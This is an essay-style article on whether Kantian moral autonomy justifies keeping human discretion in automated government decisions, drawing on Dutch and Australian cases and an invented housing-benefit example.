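# Moral autonomy and the case for human discretion in automated decisions

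## What discretion is and what an automated decision removes

Administrative discretion is an official's authority to choose among outcomes where the rules do not dictate one, or to depart from a rule for good reason. Caseworkers use it when deciding whether to cut off a benefit, and police officers use it when letting a speeding driver go with a warning. Since the 1960s, governments have passed a growing share of these choices to computers. In an automated decision, a computer system determines the outcome for a person, whether or not a human formally signs it. Some philosophers and lawyers think certain decisions should stay with people because people have moral autonomy, the capacity to recognise moral requirements by their own reasoning and to act because of them. Others think it does not matter who or what makes a decision, as long as it is correct.

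An invented example, the late-form case, illustrates the disagreement. Recipients of a housing benefit must send in a form once a year. If the form arrives more than 30 days late, the benefit stops unless the recipient had "good cause" for the delay. One claimant, who has been nursing a dying brother, sends the form 41 days late with a note explaining why. In earlier years a caseworker would have read the note and decided. The agency now uses a system that engineers trained on 200,000 past decisions to grant or refuse a waiver. The system returns a refusal, and the benefit stops.

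### Judging within a rule and departing from it

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space left open by surrounding restrictions. Dworkin distinguished two weak senses of the word from a strong one. In the first weak sense, an official has discretion when applying the standard that binds them takes judgement. Dworkin's example is a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol, who may have to think hard about which men those are and can get it wrong. In the second weak sense, an official has discretion when no one higher up can overturn their decision, as with an umpire's call. In the strong sense, an official has discretion when no standard from the authority binds them on the point in question. A sergeant who may pick any five men has discretion in this sense.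 People may still blame him for picking stupidly or out of spite, but they cannot say he disobeyed the order.

The caseworker who has the claimant's note has discretion in the weak sense, because applying the rule requires judgement. "Good cause" is a standard, and a caseworker who refuses because the claimant was rude on the telephone has misapplied it. The caseworker also has the final say only if no tribunal hears appeals. Strong discretion would require a differently worded rule, such as "the agency may continue the benefit if it sees fit".

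Whether a rule says "good cause" or "if it sees fit" affects what it could mean for a computer system to decide well. Dworkin thought that a standard like "good cause" usually has a right answer even when lawyers disagree about it, so the system's decision can be right or wrong. (His opponent, H. L. A. Hart, thought that judges have to make new law where the words of a legal rule don't settle a case.) A rule that says "if it sees fit" supplies no right answer to check the system's decision against.

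None of Dworkin's senses quite covers the official who sets a rule aside. Suppose the housing rule had no good-cause clause, so the benefit stopped after 30 days. A caseworker who kept paying the claimant would be knowingly departing from the rule for a reason. Some legal systems authorise this. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, point out that Dutch officials had to consider in every case whether to apply their agency's internal policy rules, because the rules came with a power to deviate from them. Legislators can grant a similar power by writing a hardship clause into a statute. Without such authority, departing from the rule is disobedience, even when it is humane, and it needs a different defence from the one that justifies a difficult reading of "good cause".

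### Degrees of automation

A caseworker handling a late form does several jobs, usually without noticing that they are separate. They find out what happened, decide what counts as "good cause" for lateness, apply that standard to the claimant, consider whether the agency should stand by the result, and answer for it afterwards. Automation can remove these jobs a few at a time.

| Degree of automation | What happens to the late form | What the caseworker no longer does |
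|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Programmers list the acceptable causes in advance; a clerk ticks a box and the result follows | Works out what "good cause" covers in this case |
| Advisory score | The system estimates how often past caseworkers waived the deadline in similar files; a caseworker decides | Forms the first view of the case |
| Default with override | The refusal takes effect unless a caseworker reverses it | Decides each case as a matter of course; only objecting is left |
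| Full automation | The refusal takes effect and no caseworker can stop it | Applies the standard, departs from it, or answers for the result |

The rows are not strictly ordered, because "fixed rules" describes how a system reaches a result and the other rows describe the human's role. An agency can therefore combine them, as Dutch traffic enforcement did. Bovens and Zouridis report that until 1990, an officer who stopped a speeding driver could give only a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Then cameras replaced the officers' observation, and a central agency's computers issued the fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now carried a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. A prosecutor saw the file only if the driver appealed.

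Dutch student grants went through the stages more slowly. Officials in the grants department once knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s the officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new statute in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student lodged an objection. Bovens and Zouridis call these arrangements street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy, with human involvement in individual cases falling from full to partial to none. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found system-level bureaucracy well established, with computers settling 77 per cent of Dutch child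 benefit applications in 2014 and roughly 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year.

An agency can also move from one degree to the next by revising a manual. In Australia, assessors visit older people who need help at home and enter what they learn into the Integrated Assessment Tool, using their clinical judgement and up to 11 validated clinical instruments. An algorithm then sets the person's level of funded support. The Australian National Audit Office, in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, calls the algorithm rules-based, though officials built it on data from more than 22,000 assessments. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, includes an outside review of the trial data. The reviewers said their opinion relied on the possibility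 that a human would still make the final funding decision, and they did not examine whether the system would perform well enough without one. From 1 November 2025, the department instructed assessors in its manual not to use the override to change anyone's ongoing home-support level, such as from level 3 to level 4. They could still use it for some short-term programmes and for residential care.

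The Australian assessors still do skilled work but no longer make the final decision. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judge clinically inappropriate, and recommended legislation to give them that authority. The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited money consistently, and the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were correct or count how often they were wrong, so the recommendation does not depend on a high error rate. It could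 rest on the risk of uncorrected mistakes, or on the view that someone who has met the person should be able to reject the result.

### Where the discretion goes

When the caseworker no longer makes the choice, somebody else has to decide what "good cause" covers. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this power passes to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who turn statutes into decision trees and must define every vague term. Their definitions can be legally wrong. The designers of the Dutch student finance system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it.

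Zouridis and colleagues found that the shift had gone further by 2020. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes to the software. Managers had to approve the changes, but in practice the group steered much of the development. Designers also determine which files a human ever sees. The Dutch tax authority's software set some returns aside for an official according to pre-set fraud-risk rules, so officials exercised their remaining discretion on cases the software had selected. An agency that ran the late-form system this way might send caseworkers only the files with a borderline score. A file scored as a clear refusal would never reach a caseworker, even if the score fitted the facts badly.

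With a system that learns from examples, the designers' choices are harder to spot, because few of them look like legal interpretation. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, lists choices about the type of model, the data, the labels on the data, and the adjustments after testing. In the late-form case, the engineers have to decide whether the system receives the text of a claimant's note or only a code for the type of excuse. They also have to decide whether a refusal that a tribunal later reversed counts as a refusal or a waiver, and how many wrongly continued benefits are as bad as one wrongly stopped. Together these choices settle the claimant's case, though the people making them have never heard of the claimant or the brother.

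The outcome also depends on the caseworkers who made the 200,000 decisions. If half of them thought nursing a sibling was good cause and half accepted only a spouse or a child, training turns their disagreement into a single pattern. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares AI systems in public administration to street-level officials, and argues that the systems often act like indifferent officials and can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform. An office with both strict and lenient caseworkers is unfair to people assigned a strict one, but it gives an unusual excuse some chance of reaching a sympathetic reader.

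Discretion can also arise where nobody intended it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied the data that developers use to train language models, in which annotators mark which of two answers is better. When the guiding principles conflicted or gave no clear verdict, the annotators had wide latitude and often used it arbitrarily. Models trained on such data developed their own ways of ranking the principles, which did not always match the annotators'.

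People remain behind every automated decision, but designers settle types of case in advance, while a caseworker settles one case after hearing about it. Huq argues for this reason that a demand for a human decision only makes sense as a demand about timing: a human should exercise judgement after the system has classified the particular person. Automation gives designers power over the outcome, but they do not consider the particular claimant's reasons, and under full automation perhaps no one does.

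### The performance argument

Human discretion has a poor record in places. Bovens and Zouridis report that Dutch officials gave women students smaller grants because women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive at the office by car, and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education. A computer that receives only the figures on the form cannot hold the car against the student. Cases like these lend force to what may be called the performance argument. Applied to the late form, it runs:

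1. The purpose of deciding whether to waive the deadline is to reach the right result: the benefit continues for claimants who had good cause and stops for those who did not.
2. An automated system reaches the right result at least as often as human officials do, and people can find and correct its errors at least as easily.
3. If one way of deciding serves the purpose of a decision at least as well as another, there is no good reason to insist on the other.
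4. So there is no good reason to insist that a human official decide.

Huq comes close to this position. Huq writes that unless machine errors cannot be remedied and human errors can, "there is no reason to prefer the latter". Huq also thinks the law should push public bodies to improve, and that a right to a human decision could block improvements that machines make possible. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

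Huq applied this argument to high-volume decisions that depend on an empirical prediction, and wrote in 2020 that nobody was suggesting machine learning could settle ethical questions. Whether someone has "good cause" seems at least partly an ethical question. But a system trained on past waivers replaces it with a prediction of what caseworkers would have done with a similar file, so the performance argument applies to the late-form case too. The language models that Buyl and colleagues studied go further by producing answers that favour one principle over another when the two conflict.

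Premise 2 is the factual premise, and testing it requires a standard for correct decisions. If the engineers score the system by how often it agrees with past caseworkers, a high score can show that it imitates them well, but not that it decides better than they did. Suppose instead that a panel of senior adjudicators, with the full file and plenty of time, agrees with the system in 95 cases out of 100 and with ordinary caseworkers in 88. The claimant with the dying brother may well be one of the five whom the system gets wrong. That is serious for the claimant, but it does not refute premise 2, because ordinary caseworkers would have got twelve wrong.

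Many objections to automation are objections to premise 2. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos (2025) asks which decisions agencies may standardise and which must remain under human control, and warns that tools that govern by statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases. Nursing a dying brother may be such a case. But to the extent that the worry is about mistakes, it weakens as the system improves, and an agency could address it today by sending unusual files to a person.

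Anyone arguing from moral autonomy has to grant that the system decides as well as the caseworkers or better, and still find something in human moral reasoning that counts against the conclusion. That leaves premises 1 and 3 to dispute. A waiver decision may have some purpose besides the right result, or there may be a reason to want a human decision regardless of how well it serves its purpose. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but Huq found that no jurisdiction had clearly justified such a right. The justification might concern the caseworker, who has to sign refusals they never judged; the claimant, whose note nobody read; or the citizens in whose name the agency stopped the benefit.

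## What moral autonomy means

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave moral autonomy its central place in ethics. He thought that moral requirements apply to everyone alike, and that they could do so only if they came from each person's own reason. He did not mean that people make up their own morality, though "autonomy" can suggest this because it joins the Greek words for "self" and "law".

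### Kant's argument

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant starts from a premise he expects everyone to accept, that a moral law must carry "absolute necessity". The command not to lie applies to every rational being, whatever that being wants. A claimant filling in the housing form might think, "I'd better not lie, because the agency may check." That reason doesn't apply to someone who is sure of getting away with it, but "I ought not to lie" still does. Kant called requirements that depend on a person's aims hypothetical imperatives, and moral requirements categorical imperatives.

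Kant then asks where a categorical requirement could come from. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral requirement applies to people whatever they want.
2. If it came from a desire, it would lapse for anyone who lost the desire.
3. If it came from an outside command, such as a ruler's or a god's, people would need some motive for obeying, such as fear of punishment. It would lapse for anyone without the motive.
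4. So a moral requirement has to come from a law that the will can regard as its own.
5. Such a law cannot name a particular goal, because a goal would bring back the dependence on desire. It can only require people to act on principles fit to be laws for everyone.

A will that is a law to itself in this way has what Kant called autonomy.

Step 5 is the least obvious. Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* explains it through Kant's comparison of two people who help someone in trouble. One helps because seeing suffering is painful. The other is too deep in grief to feel sympathy, and helps out of duty. Both aim to relieve the suffering, so their aims cannot explain why Kant finds moral worth only in the grieving person's act. Kant concluded that the worth lies in the maxim, the principle on which a person acts, and in whether that maxim could serve as a law.

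The argument also seems to skip a possibility between steps 3 and 4, that a duty comes neither from a desire nor from anyone's command. Schaab points out that W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, agreed that duties bind people regardless of desire, but thought they belonged to the fundamental nature of the universe. Kant's answer is that things outside the will can move a person only through an inclination, so Ross's duties would guide only people who happened to care about them. Anyone who thinks that people can simply see that cruelty is wrong, and refrain for that reason, will reject this claim about human motivation.

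Kant called the law in step 5 the categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you could will as a universal law. His best-known example is someone who borrows money on a promise they don't intend to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains why the maxim fails. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, and a false one would no longer get anyone a loan. The same goes for a claimant who invents a dying brother to excuse a late form. The excuse works only while other people are honest, because caseworkers would ignore it if all late claimants made one up.

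Heteronomy is Kant's word for the condition of a will that takes its law from something outside its own reason. That includes employers and governments, but also a person's own feelings, which Kant thought depended on temperament and circumstance. A caseworker who grants a waiver out of pity is acting heteronomously, and so is one who refuses it out of irritation. Many readers find this harsh on pity, and Kant's defenders reply that he had no objection to sympathy as long as duty ultimately determined the choice. Either way, discretion does not guarantee moral autonomy, because caseworkers with complete freedom could still decide according to their moods.

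Kant did not prove that people have autonomy. He said that most of the *Groundwork* shows only that morality would be an illusion without autonomy. His attempt at a proof in the last chapter satisfied few readers, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he instead called our subjection to the moral law a "fact of reason". The lack of a proof matters less to the debate over automated decisions than it might seem, because people on both sides assume that officials and claimants have moral obligations.

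### Whether people literally make the moral law

Kant wrote that the will must be "viewed as self-legislating". Taken literally, this means that lying is wrong for someone because they made a law against it, but then they could presumably repeal the law. If they had a good reason to make it, that reason existed before the law and they did not make it. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, review several attempts to escape this "Kantian paradox". Some scholars separate a law's content from its binding force, and say that the will supplies only the force. Others say that the "self" is practical reason, which all rational beings share, so no individual can repeal the law. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that it is hard to see how something impersonal and timeless could perform an act of legislation.

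Their own solution is that Kant never clearly claimed that people legislate the supreme principle of morality. On their reading, that principle is basic to practical reason, and nobody enacts it. People should instead regard the more specific moral laws as their own legislation. These laws, such as the law to promote other people's happiness, follow from testing maxims against the supreme principle. Even there, Kant told people to act *as if* they were giving laws. Kleingeld (2023), in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, notes that the political philosopher John Rawls taught his students a partly similar reading.

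Schaab describes an idea that many Kantians use to explain how the moral law can be the will's own without the will having enacted it. Aiming at shelter is part of building a house, so a person who piles up bricks with no thought of shelter is not building one. Similarly, aiming at principles fit for everyone may be part of willing, in which case anyone who makes choices is already answerable to the categorical imperative.

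None of the readings that Schaab finds promising lets individuals choose what morality requires. A caseworker who appeals to moral autonomy can therefore mean only that they are able to work out what anyone in their position would have reason to do, not that their personal opinions should settle the claim.

### Autonomy and dignity

Kant wrote that a thing has a price if something else can take its place, and dignity if nothing can. He named autonomy as the ground of human dignity. Schaab thinks this dignity comes from the categorical imperative itself, which requires that a maxim be one every rational being could will as a law. Autonomous beings are the ones who must be able to accept the maxim. Schaab argues against the natural reading of Kant, that autonomy is a precious property and people are precious because they have it. If people respected autonomy because they valued it as an object,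 an inclination would be guiding them, and that is heteronomy again. On Schaab's view, the claimant has dignity because the agency may act only on principles that the claimant, as a rational being, could also will.

On Schaab's reading, autonomy limits how people may treat each other. If it were instead a good like health, a government might want as much of it as possible and could keep caseworkers in order to produce more. On Schaab's reading, that argument for discretion fails because autonomy isn't a quantity to increase. Some Kant scholars come close to the view Schaab rejects, so an argument from the value of autonomy is still open, but it can't simply cite Kant as support.

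### Korsgaard's and O'Neill's versions

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures, looks for the source of obligation in the experience of deliberating. Unlike an animal, which acts on its desires, a person can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. For Korsgaard, a desire is a reason if it survives this scrutiny, which she calls reflective endorsement.

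One of Korsgaard's examples is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left everything to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves the money to a worthless nephew. Destroying the later will feels wrong, but the lawyer suspects that this feeling is a habit that is useful in most cases but misplaced in this one. Even after setting the feeling aside, the lawyer can ask why the benefits to medical research should count as a reason. The questions stop only when the lawyer reaches a principle they can endorse as a law.

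Korsgaard thinks the principle people settle on expresses their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as parent, friend or psychiatrist. Their obligations come from what that identity rules out, as when someone says, "I couldn't live with myself if I did that." Reflection forces people to be a law to themselves, but Korsgaard admits that this law could be an egoist's. It becomes the moral law only for someone who thinks of themselves as a citizen of what Kant called the kingdom of ends, a community of all rational beings under laws that each could accept. Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that everyone must think of themselves that way. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, objects that Korsgaard cannot justify the standards people use to move between their identities, and that self-legislation is therefore arbitrary.

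An office could have the same problem. One caseworker may see the job as guarding public money and another as looking after tenants. Both could reflect sincerely on the note about the dying brother and reach opposite decisions.

In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) worries that people confuse autonomy with independence. She describes a student who ran naked across Broadway with a group of male students and felt she had finally proved she was autonomous. O'Neill grants that the student showed independence from something, perhaps her parents, but wonders whether she was deferring to the men. Independent action can be heroic or brutal, so independence alone doesn't make a choice worth protecting. O'Neill also cites Thomas Hill's observation that Kant never called persons autonomous, only principles and acts of willing.

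O'Neill recommends principled autonomy, which means acting on principles that everyone could adopt. Philosophy Now's *Onora O'Neill* describes it as autonomy limited by the obligations people owe to others. If O'Neill is right, a caseworker who grants waivers on a whim is merely independent, since few people could accept "decide as the mood takes you" as a principle for all officials. A published rule that everyone could accept might meet her standard better, even if a computer applied it. O'Neill's version therefore supports discretion only where officials use it in a principled way.

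### Personal autonomy and machine autonomy

Personal autonomy means running one's life by one's own values and plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), it can concern any part of a person's life, while moral autonomy concerns moral requirements. If the claimant gave up a job to nurse the brother because that was the life they thought worth living, they exercised personal autonomy. If they could also have kept the benefit by backdating the form, but didn't because it would have been dishonest, they exercised moral autonomy too. A contented swindler can have a great deal of personal autonomy while ignoring every moral requirement they recognise.

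Machine autonomy means only that a system operates without human direction. The agency's software is autonomous in this sense if it reads forms and stops payments overnight while the office is empty. Whether a machine could reason morally is a separate question.

### Having the capacity and using it

Moral autonomy is a capacity that people can have without using. Imagine three caseworkers each receive the claimant's note. Ana refuses the waiver without reading the note. Ben reads it, thinks it over, and refuses because he believes that only a spouse's illness should excuse anyone. Carla reads it, finds out that the brother had nobody else, and grants the waiver.

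Ana, Ben and Carla all have moral autonomy. Ana didn't use it, Ben arguably used it badly, and Carla used it well. Korsgaard allows for cases like Ana's by distinguishing the reflective structure of the human mind from thoughtfulness, which varies from person to person. Kant allows for cases like Ben's when he says that applying moral laws takes judgement "sharpened through experience".

Dignity in Kant's sense belongs to everyone who has the capacity. The Stanford entry on Kant explains that people have equal moral status however little they have developed or used it, and that they keep this status when asleep or in a coma. (Kantians disagree about people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, who may lack even the bare capacity. Some of these people receive state benefits, so an argument that rests on the claimant's moral autonomy may not cover everyone who needs it.)

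Ana, Ben, Carla and the claimant all keep their capacities as moral agents under the agency's new system, but the caseworkers lose a chance to use their moral reasoning on this file. An argument for discretion therefore has to explain why using it matters. If the explanation is that caseworkers like Carla reach better decisions, the argument fails wherever the system decides as well as she does.

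### From a capacity to a claim about who decides

Arguments for human discretion based on moral autonomy differ in whose autonomy they appeal to. Each starts from a different objection to the automated refusal and depends on a different claim that still needs to be proved.

| Whose autonomy | The complaint | What it leaves to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The official's | The caseworker must sign a refusal they had no chance to judge | That officials should exercise their own moral judgement when they do the public's work |
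| The judged person's | The claimant gave a reason, and nobody considered it | That respect for the claimant takes a human decision, beyond a fair rule and a correct result |
| The citizens' | The agency acts in the citizens' name, but no citizen judged this case | That citizens who make the rules must also apply them |

The appeal to citizens draws on a political comparison. The Stanford entry on Kant compares an autonomous will to a free state, whose citizens obey only laws that are in some sense of their own making. Kleingeld points out in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy* that Kant was lecturing on legal and political theory during the months in which he wrote the *Groundwork*. But the comparison does not show that a self-governing people must have humans decide every benefit claim.

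A deeper difficulty with these arguments is that Kant, Korsgaard and O'Neill describe what wills, reasons and principles are like, which doesn't directly establish who should decide a case. This is easy to miss because "autonomy" has several meanings. The Stanford entry on autonomy reports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the word can mean a capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, or a set of rights. Someone can therefore start by arguing that people have the capacity and conclude that they have a right, without noticing that the meaning has changed.

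Having moral autonomy does not entitle anyone to decide. The claimant's neighbour has as much of it as any caseworker, but has no authority to grant the waiver. A judge whose sister is suing someone must hand the case to a colleague, though the judge's moral reasoning may be sound. A decision may not even require it. When a school has more applicants than places, it can draw lots, and parents may accept the result as fair even though a lottery has no moral autonomy.

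Kant's own test doesn't by itself show that a human must decide, either. The test is whether the people affected could will the principle behind an action. Suppose the principle is "a reliable system decides late-form cases, and a tribunal corrects its mistakes". A claimant who knows how Ana and Ben decide might well be able to will that. The agency would then be treating the claimant as Kant requires, unless something about handing the decision to a machine makes the principle impossible for a rational person to accept. A defender of human discretion who relies on Kant has to explain what would make it unacceptable.

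## Applying rules to cases, and what Kant allows public officials

Someone or something has to determine whether the note about the dying brother counts as "good cause." Kant argued that no further rule could settle this, which seems to support discretion. But when he wrote directly about officials and courts, he gave them much less freedom than a defender of discretion would want.

### The rule regress

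In *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant separates the understanding, which supplies rules, from judgement, which works out whether a particular thing falls under a rule. He then considers whether logic could supply rules for judgement as well. His argument that it could not runs roughly as follows:

1. To use a rule, someone has to tell whether the case falls under it.
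2. Suppose a second rule explains how to tell.
3. The second rule is also a rule, so using it takes judgement too.
4. A third rule would have the same problem, and so would any after it.
5. So at some point judgement has to apply a rule without another rule to guide it.

Suppose the housing agency's caseworkers disagree about "good cause", and the agency specifies that the term includes the serious illness of a close relative. The caseworkers then have to decide whether an adult brother is a close relative. The agency responds by defining a close relative as anyone who lives in the claimant's household. The next claim involves a brother who moved in for the last two months of his life. However long the manual gets, a caseworker still has to decide how its rules apply to each case.

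This argument leaves open how much judgement a rule needs. Applying "more than 30 days late" takes a date stamp and a subtraction. An agency could also replace "good cause" with a list of boxes that nearly everyone would tick in the same way. Some claimants would fit the boxes badly, and somebody, perhaps the claimant, would still have to match the claimant's circumstances to a box. The regress shows that judgement can't disappear entirely, but an agency can reduce it a great deal or move it to someone else.

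Kant called judgement a "peculiar talent" that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them, either because they lack the natural ability or because they haven't had enough practice with examples. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, but that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them start using rules as formulas. He compared examples to a go-cart, the wheeled frame that kept toddlers upright while they learned to walk. On his account, an agency that keeps its human caseworkers can't assume they have a talent for judgement, even if they know the rules well.

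### Determining and reflecting judgement

In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant distinguished two ways of relating a case to a rule. In determining judgement, a person already has the rule and places the case under it. In reflecting judgement, the person has only the case and must look for the rule.

Carla, the caseworker who reads the claimant's note carefully, might use either kind of judgement. If the guidance lists "caring for a seriously ill family member" as good cause, her judgement is determining, because she already has a rule and checks whether the claimant was caring for the brother and whether he was seriously ill.

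Now suppose the guidance gives only two examples of good cause, the claimant's own illness and lost post. The note fits neither, but the guidance doesn't say that the list is complete. Carla has to start from the note and ask what illness and lost post have in common. Perhaps in both cases nobody could reasonably have expected the claimant to send the form on time. The same seems true of a claimant who was nursing a dying man who had no one else. She can check that this principle doesn't excuse too much by testing it on other cases, such as a claimant who forgot the form during a long holiday. Once she is satisfied with it, she applies it as she would any other rule.

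Kant introduced reflecting judgement to explain how people find order in nature and why they call things beautiful, not how officials decide cases. A scientist faced with many separate regularities looks for a few laws that unite them, and has to assume that nature is orderly enough for a human mind to succeed. Kant said that judgement prescribes this assumption as a law to itself, not to nature, and called this "heautonomy". Despite its name, heautonomy does not connect discretion with moral autonomy, because this law guides people's inquiries into nature and has nothing to do with what they owe each other.

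Moral and legal decisions don't fit the distinction well. *Reflections of Reason* (2023) explains that practical judgement aims to bring about something that doesn't exist yet, which is hard to describe as relating a given particular to a universal. Most commentators have therefore avoided explaining practical judgement in these terms. Cambi nevertheless applies them to legal proceedings in *Outsourcing Judgement*, and asks whether courts could hand either kind of judgement to large language models. That question is useful for the late-form system, as long as nobody treats the answer as Kant's own.

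### Whether the judgement has to be human

The regress argument is easy to apply to a program that follows fixed rules. Its engineers can add as many rules as they like, but someone has to decide that the claimant's situation counts as "caring" before the program can apply them. The argument is harder to apply to the late-form system, which learned from past decisions without anyone writing it a rule for good cause. Kant thought that people, too, sharpen their judgement through examples and practice.

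Lawyers have long known that examples help decide cases that rules alone cannot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) illustrates this with the rule "no vehicles in the park". The word "vehicles" gets its meaning from examples, which people extend by analogy to cases nobody predicted. Adding detail to the rule's text will not cover every new case. If people apply rules this way, a system that learns from examples may be doing something similar.

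In *Judging Machines*, Schubbach (2019) uses Kant's analysis of judgement to describe deep learning networks, which are layered systems trained on data. Because training determines what such a network does, nobody can explain or justify its results by pointing to a predefined procedure. Schubbach concludes that the results need a new form of justification, which is different from needing a human judge.

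A network does follow rules, since it adds and multiplies numbers in a fixed order, but none of those rules is about good cause. Carla's brain cells also obey physical laws, and nobody concludes from this that she is looking up the answer in a rulebook. If the regress leaves room for judgement in her case, it also leaves room for something in the network that does the same job. We can't tell from the regress whether that something should be called "judgement".

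The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested a more promising difference between people and machines. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains his argument that people can interpret any rule to fit any action. Interpretation alone therefore can't settle what counts as following a rule. Wittgenstein looked instead to training, custom and the public standards by which people correct each other. Saul Kripke later illustrated the problem with "quus", an invented operation that gives the same answers as "plus" for every sum a person has done so far and different answers after that. The person's past sums can't show which operation they were following.

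The late-form system's training data have the same gap. If none of the 200,000 files concerned a foster mother, the decisions fit a rule that excuses people who nurse foster mothers just as well as a rule that doesn't. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), which tests language models on versions of Kripke's problem, notes that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while for a model at test time there is only a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. Carla's colleagues at the agency question her refusals, tribunals overturn some of them, and she adjusts, whereas the system has not changed since its training ended.

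An agency could narrow this gap by retraining the system after every tribunal ruling. It would still need the tribunal, because on Wittgenstein's view the standard of correctness lies in the practice of people who correct one another. This is a good reason to keep people in the process, for example to hear appeals and check the system's outputs, but not to have a person decide every late form. A tribunal that heard a few hundred appeals a year might be enough to sustain the practice.

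Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, make a stronger claim for human judgment. They divide *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, into not-knowing, emotions, sensory perception, experience, intuition, theoretical knowledge (*episteme*) and craft skill (*techne*), and argue that most of these don't transfer to automated systems. Not-knowing means staying alert to what the available information leaves out, as a skilled nurse does when a seemingly routine case might be something more serious. They argue that an automated system can't do this because it needs known data and preset goals.

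The paper is conceptual and doesn't compare the decisions of people and machines. A caseworker who senses a family crisis behind a curt note may well decide better than a system that never asks for more information. But an agency could instruct a language model to ask the claimant for more details. If a system makes worse decisions because it lacks emotions or intuition, that counts against the factual premise of the performance argument. Otherwise, Koutsikouri and colleagues would need to explain why the claimant should care that the system lacks them.

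### What Kant expected of officials

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant mocked those who relied on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a physician for their diet. He urged people to think for themselves, but he told officials to obey.

Kant distinguished between public and private uses of reason, but he meant almost the reverse of what those terms suggest today. People use their reason publicly when they address readers as scholars, and this use must always be free. They use it privately when they act in a civil post, where a government may narrowly restrict it because public business needs "a certain mechanism" in which some people act as passive parts. An army officer on duty must not debate the usefulness of an order, but may publish criticisms of the army. A clergyman must teach his church's doctrine even if it doesn't fully convince him, but may publish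 his objections. By the same reasoning, a caseworker whose agency says to accept the system's refusals should do so, but could publish an article against the system outside work.

A defender of discretion can reply that Kant forbids officials to dispute their orders, and that a caseworker who decides whether nursing a brother counts as "good cause" is carrying hers out. The regress supports this reply, because obeying a rule always takes some judgement. But the reply justifies Carla's use of judgement only while her orders require it. If the legislature gives the decision to the system, she is no longer under orders to judge the case.

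Kant also set a limit to obedience. A clergyman who found that the doctrine contradicted true religion could not keep his post in good conscience and would have to resign. An official therefore remains responsible for staying in the job. This gives a troubled caseworker a reason to leave, but no authority to grant the waiver. (The legal philosopher Joseph Raz later developed a fuller account of when an order should replace a person's own weighing of reasons.)

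Kant's view that officials should be free to criticize their institutions publicly, as scholars, may be more useful to the defender of human discretion. An officer can write well about the army's mistakes because he has seen them. If no caseworker reads the notes that come with late forms, nobody inside the agency will know what the system gets wrong, and the public criticism Kant wanted will be poorly informed. This is a reason for officials to read files, perhaps a random sample, though they could do that without deciding any of the cases.

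In his essay, Kant also tests laws by asking whether a people could have imposed them on itself. He used this test against a church assembly that wanted to bind its members to an unchangeable creed. He argued that no generation may stop later ones from correcting its errors, though people might accept a fixed creed for a short time while they looked for a better one. An automated system that nobody could question or revise would fail this test, but a system seems likely to pass if the agency publishes its results and the legislature can correct its faults.

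Kant's essay ends with the hope that governments will treat people, who are "more than machines", in accordance with their dignity. He was writing about people who had learned to think freely and the government's interest in letting them do so, though out of context the line can sound like a verdict on automated decisions. He saw no conflict between their dignity and the mechanism he had prescribed for officials a few pages earlier.

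### Right without motive

Motives matter greatly in Kant's moral theory, but his theory of law leaves them out. *The Science of Right* defines an action as right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, which concerns only outward conduct. A creditor's right to repayment means that someone may force the debtor to pay, whether or not the debtor feels any obligation. Ethics also requires people to respect others' rights out of duty, which the law can't require.

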